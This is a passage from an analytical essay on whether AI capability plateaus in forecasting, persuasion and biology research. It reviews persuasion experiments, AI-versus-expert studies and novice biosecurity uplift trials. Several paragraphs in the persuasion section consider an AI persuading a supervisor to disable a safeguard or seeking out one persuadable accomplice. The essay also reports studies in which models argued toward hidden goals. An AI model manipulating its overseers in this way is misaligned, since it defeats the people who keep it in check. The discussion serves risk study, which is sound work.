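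How much new data could help depends on whether the missing facts already exist when someone makes the forecast. Voters' current intentions exist, and an AI with access to millions of private conversations might estimate them more accurately than any pollster. But if the result depends on a storm on polling day, no practical amount of data will make the storm predictable two months ahead, which is far beyond the limit of weather forecasting. Most political events probably depend on both kinds of fact, and nobody knows in what proportion.

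Running the same situation many times would be the most direct way to measure irreducible error, which is impossible with an election but easy with a computer game. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, change one thing, and see the range of outcomes. They could then estimate q directly and calculate how far each forecaster is from the limit. The result would apply only to the game, but it could show whether skilled forecasters tend to get close to a limit they can't see.

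### Two cases where experts were far from the limit

Superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Alexander gives another example of the same mistake. In the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

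Errors that mostly point in the same direction are usually reducible, because a simple correction would remove much of them. For the company leaders, Todd suggests assuming that whatever they predict for the next six months will take six to 18 months. The leaders' better record may also reflect private knowledge of their own models, which would be another case of more data lowering the error.

However, all these questions depend on how fast AI improves, so the errors on them are closer to one large mistake than to many independent ones. Other forecasts of AI did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was an underestimate of 20 percentage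 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about geopolitics, so mistaken forecasts about AI don't refute it. But those mistakes do show that people with the best forecasting records in geopolitics can be far from the limit of forecasting accuracy when the world changes faster than it used to.

The gap is larger in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study of Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO, which the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the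 time and the physicians 47%.

Specialists might have done better than generalists on the hardest cases, and a simulated patient is easier to examine than a real one. But the trained physicians were far from the best possible performance, even on the more ordinary cases.

Diagnosis differs from political forecasting because the patient already has the disease, so the right tests can remove most of the uncertainty. The result of next year's election depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is most plausible for questions of that kind.

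## Persuasion: what experiments show about levelling off

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Researchers can compare the two by having some participants talk to an AI and others to a human expert, but they have mostly tested persuasion that leaves people with less to lose. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led many of the largest experiments.

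### What the experiments measure

The fear is that an AI could talk people into harming their own interests, for example by persuading a supervisor to switch off a safeguard. Experiments measure milder kinds of persuasion.

Most of these experiments measure a change in stated attitude. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, read a message or have a conversation, and then rate their agreement again. The effect is the difference between the average final ratings of this group and a control group, in percentage points. Changing a rating has no consequences for the participant, and many people have no firm view on the policies involved.

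Some researchers ask the same question again weeks or months later to see how much of the change persists. Others measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small payment. These acts are closer to the case people fear because they require some sacrifice, but the sacrifice is very small and usually supports a cause the participant can be proud of.

### Model size and the shape of a logarithm

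The best-known evidence that persuasion levels off comes from a study of single written messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to an assumed 300 billion or more. The experiment ran in the spring of 2024 with 25,982 American adults, and those in the treatment groups each read one message.

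A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points and a doubling adds 0.9.

Logarithmic growth is easy to mistake for saturation. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and the next 2.9 points require going to 700 billion. On a linear scale, the curve soon looks almost flat, but a logarithm never stops growing. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, nevertheless described the result as both a logarithmic law and evidence of "an imminent ceiling".

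The published version adds a better argument for a ceiling. A log-logistic curve, which eventually flattens, fitted the data slightly better than a logarithmic one. For a model a hundred times larger than one with 300 billion parameters, the log-logistic curve predicts a gain of only 1.25 points, while the logarithmic curve predicts 5.8 and a power law up to 5. Yet the three curves fitted the existing data almost equally well, with average prediction errors of 1.40, 1.47 and 1.51.

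The researchers also examined why larger models did better. They scored each message for coherence, meaning whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Larger models scored higher, and after adjusting for this score, size no longer had a significant effect. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on this measure. This would explain a plateau, but the experiment did not vary coherence independently of size, so something else that improves with size could be responsible.

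### Conversation raised the apparent limit

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) let people talk to the models instead, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Any limit that single messages were approaching was therefore partly due to the format. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

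The experiments also separated several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing used in training | 1.6 (predicted) |
| A hundred times the computing used in training | 3.2 (predicted) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
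| An instruction to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness again rose logarithmically with scale. But the two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. A forecast based on size alone would have missed this gap. Among commercial models, which had all been post-trained differently, size had no reliable effect.

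Personalisation added surprisingly little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant benefit from tailoring single messages to the reader. These experiments gave the models a few facts about each person, such as age, party and initial opinion, so they can't show what a model could do with years of someone's private messages.

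Whether emphasising facts makes a model more persuasive may depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven models from 2025 the same instruction to emphasise facts and tested them with 19,145 participants. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, and it had no benefit overall.

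They also compared AI conversations with campaign advertisements. On immigration, the conversations increased support for a policy by 20 points, while a video increased it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the conversations increased support by 14 points and the advertisements by about 6, although the second figure comes from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the participants. An older model in that earlier study had done no better than the advertisements. AI persuasion was therefore still improving in 2025, though a conversation takes much longer than a 60-second video.

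### Persuasion and accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to emphasise facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

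False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. It is more likely that models persuade by making many claims, and get more of them wrong as they make more. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore disappear if future models make fewer mistakes.

Listeners' own judgment provides little protection against false claims, at least in a short conversation. In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had made things up.

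### AI against paid human persuaders

Until recently, AI and people seemed about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference. But most earlier comparisons used ordinary people or older models.

The 2026 experiment gave the human persuaders substantial advantages. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Listeners exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether the partner was human.

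| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

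This shows that even the best human persuaders were at least four points below the ceiling for changing stated opinions in typed conversations between strangers. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they explicitly set aside tests in which people lose little or nothing by being persuaded.

How much further the AI's advantage could grow depends partly on its source. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to have won by providing more material, with no sign that it argued better word for word.

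That advantage can't keep growing in the same way. At about 294 words per reply and six or seven replies, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation. An adult reading 240 words a minute needs eight of the 14 minutes to read that much, and couldn't read three times as much in the time available. Further gains would have to come from longer conversations or better word choice, and nobody knows how much better the words could be.

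Most of the effect also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

In the last part of the same experiment, the AI competed with fundraisers from a company that had previously raised money for Save the Children. Listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

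In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign petitions, using a sample of 14,779 British adults. Signing required going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with the AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

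In both studies, the correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced was close to zero. A plateau in attitude experiments is therefore weak evidence about whether influence on behaviour has levelled off. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting sympathisers to act is a form of influence, but it is very different from getting people to act against their interests.

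Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to the feared case, because the AI had a hidden goal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026) asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make a decision about public policy, investments or health supplements. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one option without revealing that this was its goal, while a control group read cards with a similar slant. Participants could then commit some of their bonus to the option they preferred.

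The AI changed people's minds more often than the cards did in all three areas, but in health only when it had instructions to manipulate. The investment task was the only one in which it made people significantly more willing to commit money. In the policy task, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies with manipulative tactics from 9% to 30% but did not make the AI significantly more successful.

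Even these choices had much lower stakes than the ones people fear. The sums were small, the investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm in such an experiment would be unethical, so trials are unlikely to provide direct evidence about seriously self-destructive choices.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

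All these participants had agreed to their conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues without being asked. They built an assistant, which 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

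The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason was lack of opportunity. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations after allowing for the users who never encountered the argument. The hidden arguments were also shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212.

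The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but mostly measured the hidden arguments' effect days or weeks later. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden arguments' effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, though this group was not a random sample.

Users also rated the secretly persuasive assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company or an AI that tried harder to persuade might have more effect per conversation but lose more of its audience.

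This is good evidence that restrained, hidden persuasion by an ordinary chatbot is weak. It does little to show that persuasion has a ceiling, because the assistant was told to raise the subject only in passing and at most once in a relevant session.

### What could create a true ceiling

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* cites theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits on persuasion. Fixed convictions are an obvious candidate for such a limit. In the contest with expert humans, the AI won over 48% of listeners who started out opposed, while the various groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%. The other 52% may include people whom no argument could move, but they may also include people who needed more time. Most of the issues were ones on which people can change their minds without changing their friends, job or religion, so the share who switch would probably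 be lower where convictions are firmer.

Attention imposes a firmer limit. People read at a limited speed, speech carries few bits per second, and most people rarely choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Attention is a *rate limit*, because an argument too long for one conversation may fit into ten. A supervisor whose job is to read an AI's work also gives it far more attention than a typical voter would.

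Distrust reduces persuasion but has not stopped it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with an OpenAI model. Warning them that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. People might grow more suspicious after a well-known scandal, or less suspicious after years of good advice.

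Competing messages could matter more than any of these. In most of the experiments, nobody argued the other side during the conversation. If two equally capable systems argued opposite sides, their effects might largely cancel, however persuasive each was alone. This would limit a system's influence only while the listener also heard from an equally good opponent, so an AI could escape the limit by speaking to someone privately.

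### Effect per message and total influence

Even a firm ceiling on the effect of one message would not limit total influence to the same extent. A rough formula for a campaign is

total influence = people reached × average effect × share of the effect that lasts.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people reached varies much more than the effect on each person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. For example, a conversation that changed 21 votes in a hundred and reached 10,000 people would change 2,100 votes, but a weak message that changed one vote in a hundred and reached 10 million people would change 100,000. Short experiments hold reach fixed because the researchers pay every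 participant to take part.

They mostly hold duration fixed too. Suppose each conversation moves someone by d points and a share s of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total after many conversations approaches

d + ds + ds² + … = d/(1 − s).

About 40% of GPT-4o's effect survived for a month, so the total effect of monthly conversations would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one. If the effect decayed at a steady rate, about 81% would survive for a week, and the total effect of weekly conversations would level off at about five times the effect of one. Both estimates assume that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful because the best arguments probably come early. Velez and colleagues found no sign in their weekly surveys that effects accumulated, but most users had received very little persuasion.

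Short experiments also barely vary how much listeners trust the persuader. The human and AI persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and a friend, doctor or long-used assistant might do better. In the eight-week trial, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice of target may matter most in the feared case of an AI that needs one accomplice. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and nobody else moved. The difference might not matter to a political campaign, but it would matter a great deal to such an AI, because it could look for the unusually persuadable person. Averages over paid volunteers do not show how far that person could be persuaded to go.

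These arguments mean that a flat curve for single messages is weak evidence about a superintelligence's total influence. But using many routes to influence also gives people more chances to notice, and an AI trying to persuade its supervisors can't replace them at will with a more gullible group.

### A trial that could tell the difference

To distinguish a real ceiling on persuasion from a limit of the experiment's design, researchers would have to vary the persuader and the conditions together. They could take several models of increasing ability, with similar post-training, and randomly assign people to one, four or sixteen conversations with one model. Some participants would also hear an opposing argument. The researchers would measure a real choice that involves a small sacrifice, then measure it again months later.

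The trial would also need to check that the choice could change at all, for example by paying another group to make it. If 60% of the paid group made the choice, while every model levelled off at persuading 20% of people however many conversations it had, this would be good evidence of a ceiling on persuasion by argument. If the plateau rose with more conversations, the earlier limit came from the trial's design. If better models kept doing better under the same conditions, there would be no plateau.

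Such a trial would have to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a difference of 1.6 points between two models, the predicted gain from ten times the computing, would take about 2,500 people per model, or 5,000 in total. Testing whether that difference changes by 1.6 points with repeated conversations would take about 20,000. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that one short partisan news article or video could affect opinions for a week, but concluded that testing whether such effects accumulate would take an unrealistic number of participants.

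Researchers have begun longer studies. *Talk2AI* (2026) collects conversations in which each person discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that long studies may be necessary for strongly held opinions, since a few conversations are unlikely to change them.

If models of very different ability all levelled off at about the same point, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit than any single experiment so far. But it would apply only to the kinds of choice that researchers can ethically ask people to make, and to persuaders no more capable than the best model tested.

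## Laboratory throughput in biology

Laboratory throughput, the number of useful experiments a laboratory can finish in a given time, limits how fast anyone can learn about living things. To find out what a gene does, a biologist has to change it in a living cell, wait for the cell to respond, and measure the result. This is slower than testing an argument, since a persuader can tell within minutes whether it has worked.

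### Why biologists can't just calculate the answer

A human cell has about 20,000 genes, and the effect of changing one often depends on which others are active. These genes form about 200 million pairs and more than a trillion groups of three. An experiment on a billion cells would have only five cells for each pair, so nobody can measure every combination.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei names three obstacles to applying intelligence to biology: slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things. When he measured the proteins in biological samples, he found that even huge datasets didn't record which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. A more intelligent analyst can't recover information that the instrument didn't record.

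The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest that tests how far AI can replace such measurements. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) describes this year's contest, which 805 teams completed. They had to predict how gene activity in three kinds of cell would change when researchers turned down each of 300 genes. Arc gave them data only on untreated cells of those kinds, but they could use experiments on other cells, and public data already covered nearly all 300 genes.

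The leading teams all started from responses measured in other cells, then adjusted them for the new cells. The company Xaira, which finished third, had trained a large model on more than 37 million cells, but it also combined the model's predictions with results from earlier experiments. Two independent researchers came second using only public data collected from 128 studies.

Even the best models missed much of the difference between cell types. For the same gene, the ten best models in the validation round predicted responses in different cells that had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The winning team's model typically predicted about 500 significant changes in gene activity, while experiments usually found 22 to 44. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement in another cell line.

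Cells may not always be so hard to predict. AlphaFold made many experiments on protein shapes unnecessary, and a better model could do the same for experiments on cells. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and a model of the cell would also need data that someone has to produce first.

### Serial time and parallel capacity

*Serial time* is the time taken by steps in a project that must follow one another because each depends on the result of the last. *Parallel capacity* is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at once. Spending more on incubators, robots and staff can increase parallel capacity, but it can't make a given cell divide faster.

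Suppose a brewer wants to find the lowest sugar concentration at which a yeast will grow, out of 1,000 possible levels, and each test takes two days. Testing the middle level shows which half contains the answer, so one test at a time takes 10 rounds. With k tests in each round, the brewer can divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Days | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
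| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 4 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 2 | 999 |

More capacity shortens the search, but the cost rises rapidly, and the search takes at least two days on any budget. Throughput is therefore a rate limit, though a better method might reduce the delay. If the brewer found a chemical sign of growth that appears within an hour, the whole search could take an hour.

Amodei says a round of experiments takes days or weeks for much work on cells, months for animals, and years or decades for people. Ageing is the extreme case. He thinks AI might help to double the human lifespan within a decade, but that nobody would know by then that it had worked. Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement in the body today that predicts how long someone will live. They would first have to show that the biomarker predicts lifespan,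 which requires long records of people's lives.

Automation mostly lets a laboratory run more experiments in parallel. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that robots and AI already run experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. A robot that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. The extra hours help most when an experiment is waiting for staff, and least when it is waiting for a culture that needs two more days to grow.

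James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says that automated laboratories can mostly run certain chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). He adds that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup that faster thinking can bring to a project that also involves waiting. It is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors.

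Suppose a project takes one year. Let p be the share of that time that intelligence can shorten, and s the factor by which it shortens it. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If intelligence speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) as s grows without limit. Unlimited intelligence would therefore at most double the pace if laboratory waiting takes half the time, or increase it at most tenfold if waiting takes a tenth.

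| Share that intelligence can shorten | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses the law to argue against claims that AI will soon transform biomedical research. New AI systems can do in hours the reading and data analysis that used to take a team weeks or months. But if reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by just under 5%. The rest of the time is spent breeding mice, recruiting patients, repeating failed experiments and waiting for approvals. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award.

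The weakness of this argument is that p can change. The law assumes the project's steps stay the same, but a more intelligent researcher might choose a quicker experiment or reorganise the laboratory. Blekhman's own best example shows this. A start-up called Capable announced a laboratory that can go from a drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six parts uses AI to design drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approvals in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

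Blekhman concludes that the speed came from rebuilding the laboratory. This seems right, and it implies that much of the usual waiting had nothing to do with how fast cells grow. People can shorten a grant application or a queue for equipment by changing how they work, and a superintelligence might find many more such changes. The time that no reorganisation can remove is probably a much smaller share of today's projects than the total waiting time, though nobody seems to have measured it.

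### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Besides analysing data, these copies would design experiments, direct people and robots, and invent new methods of measurement.

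His main argument is that most progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes, and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He guesses that about one major new tool or technique appears each year, and that together they account for more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small projects without much support. And some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

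The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because part of those 25 years went to experiments on what CRISPR does in bacteria. More intelligence would have shortened that work by an unknown amount.

For a single project, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speed-up only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of the project's current duration. Amodei's estimate concerns a whole field, so it doesn't depend on this condition. Ten times as many research teams, each working at today's speed, could make ten times as many discoveries a year if the discoveries don't depend on one another. He believes that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent in this way.

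Where discoveries do depend on one another, extra teams can't speed them up. If a treatment needed five discoveries in order, and each took three rounds of six-month animal experiments, it would take at least seven and a half years, however many laboratories worked on it. This is why Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, although he is open to a thousand years in five to ten.

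Clinical trials might also get shorter. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes only about 40 patients per group. Better drugs would need much smaller trials, which could finish recruiting sooner, but the patients would take just as long to recover.

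Critics disagree about whether Amodei is too optimistic or too cautious. Blekhman thinks AI currently eases almost none of the real bottlenecks and that institutions will have to change first, as companies did before computers raised their productivity. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) suggests that if AI keeps roughly its present mix of abilities, it might speed up some tasks a hundredfold, but novel experiment design and conceptual understanding only a little. If so, it would help least with the rare discoveries that Amodei's estimate depends on.

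Critics who find Amodei too cautious ask how anyone could be confident that none of these bottlenecks has a workaround. He partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to get around more of them over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. He and these critics disagree mostly about how much of today's serial time is unavoidable. His tenfold figure is, as he says, an informed guess.

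### Choosing better experiments

Better design can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose a company has 1,000 compounds that might remove a stain, and 10 of them work. If it tests them in random order, it will need about 91 tests on average to find one that works. If an AI can pick out 50 compounds that include five of the ones that work, the average falls to 8.5.

Whether this saves time depends on how many tests a laboratory can run at once. A laboratory that can run 300 has a 97% chance of finding a good compound in its first round without help from AI, so better choices would save it money but little time. A laboratory that can run only ten would need nine or ten rounds on average if it tested compounds in random order, but usually only one if it used the AI's list. Intelligence therefore saves the most time where experiments are scarce and slow, as they are with animals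 and patients.

AI systems are not yet good at these choices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) presents 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. Each task gave an AI agent the evidence a laboratory had at one point in its work and asked the agent to choose the next step. The researchers marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, with 95% intervals of 34% to 48% and 33% to 49%. The weakest of the five agents tested met 18%.

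The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed they often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests training could improve their choices. The score measures agreement with human scientists, so a system that found a better experiment than the laboratory's own would lose marks. The test therefore can't show how much a superintelligence would save.

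If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, untested ideas should accumulate, and this seems to be happening. Hall describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also identifies testing AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck.

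### A trial with 153 beginners

Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge. If it is hard to put into words, an AI that can only give written advice may not help a beginner much. *Uplift* is how much better people do with AI help than similar people do without it.

Biosecurity researchers began measuring uplift because AI systems were doing well on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers did not know whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory results.

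*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far, led by the non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the work of producing a virus. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

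The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

The other results slightly favored the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was 69% against 55%, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely.

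The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. They are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

A study of biology tasks done on computers, with no laboratory work, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of questions and problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

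| What the study measured | Result with AI, relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Success at a typical laboratory task, pooled estimate (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The ratios aren't directly comparable, because answering a question correctly is a different kind of success from finishing weeks of practical work. But the contrast shows that a high score on a written test can greatly overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

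### What the null result can show

A null result means a trial found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly hindering or greatly helping with those tasks.

The trial was uninformative on this point because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result. Their combined forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, also much too high. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI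 had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

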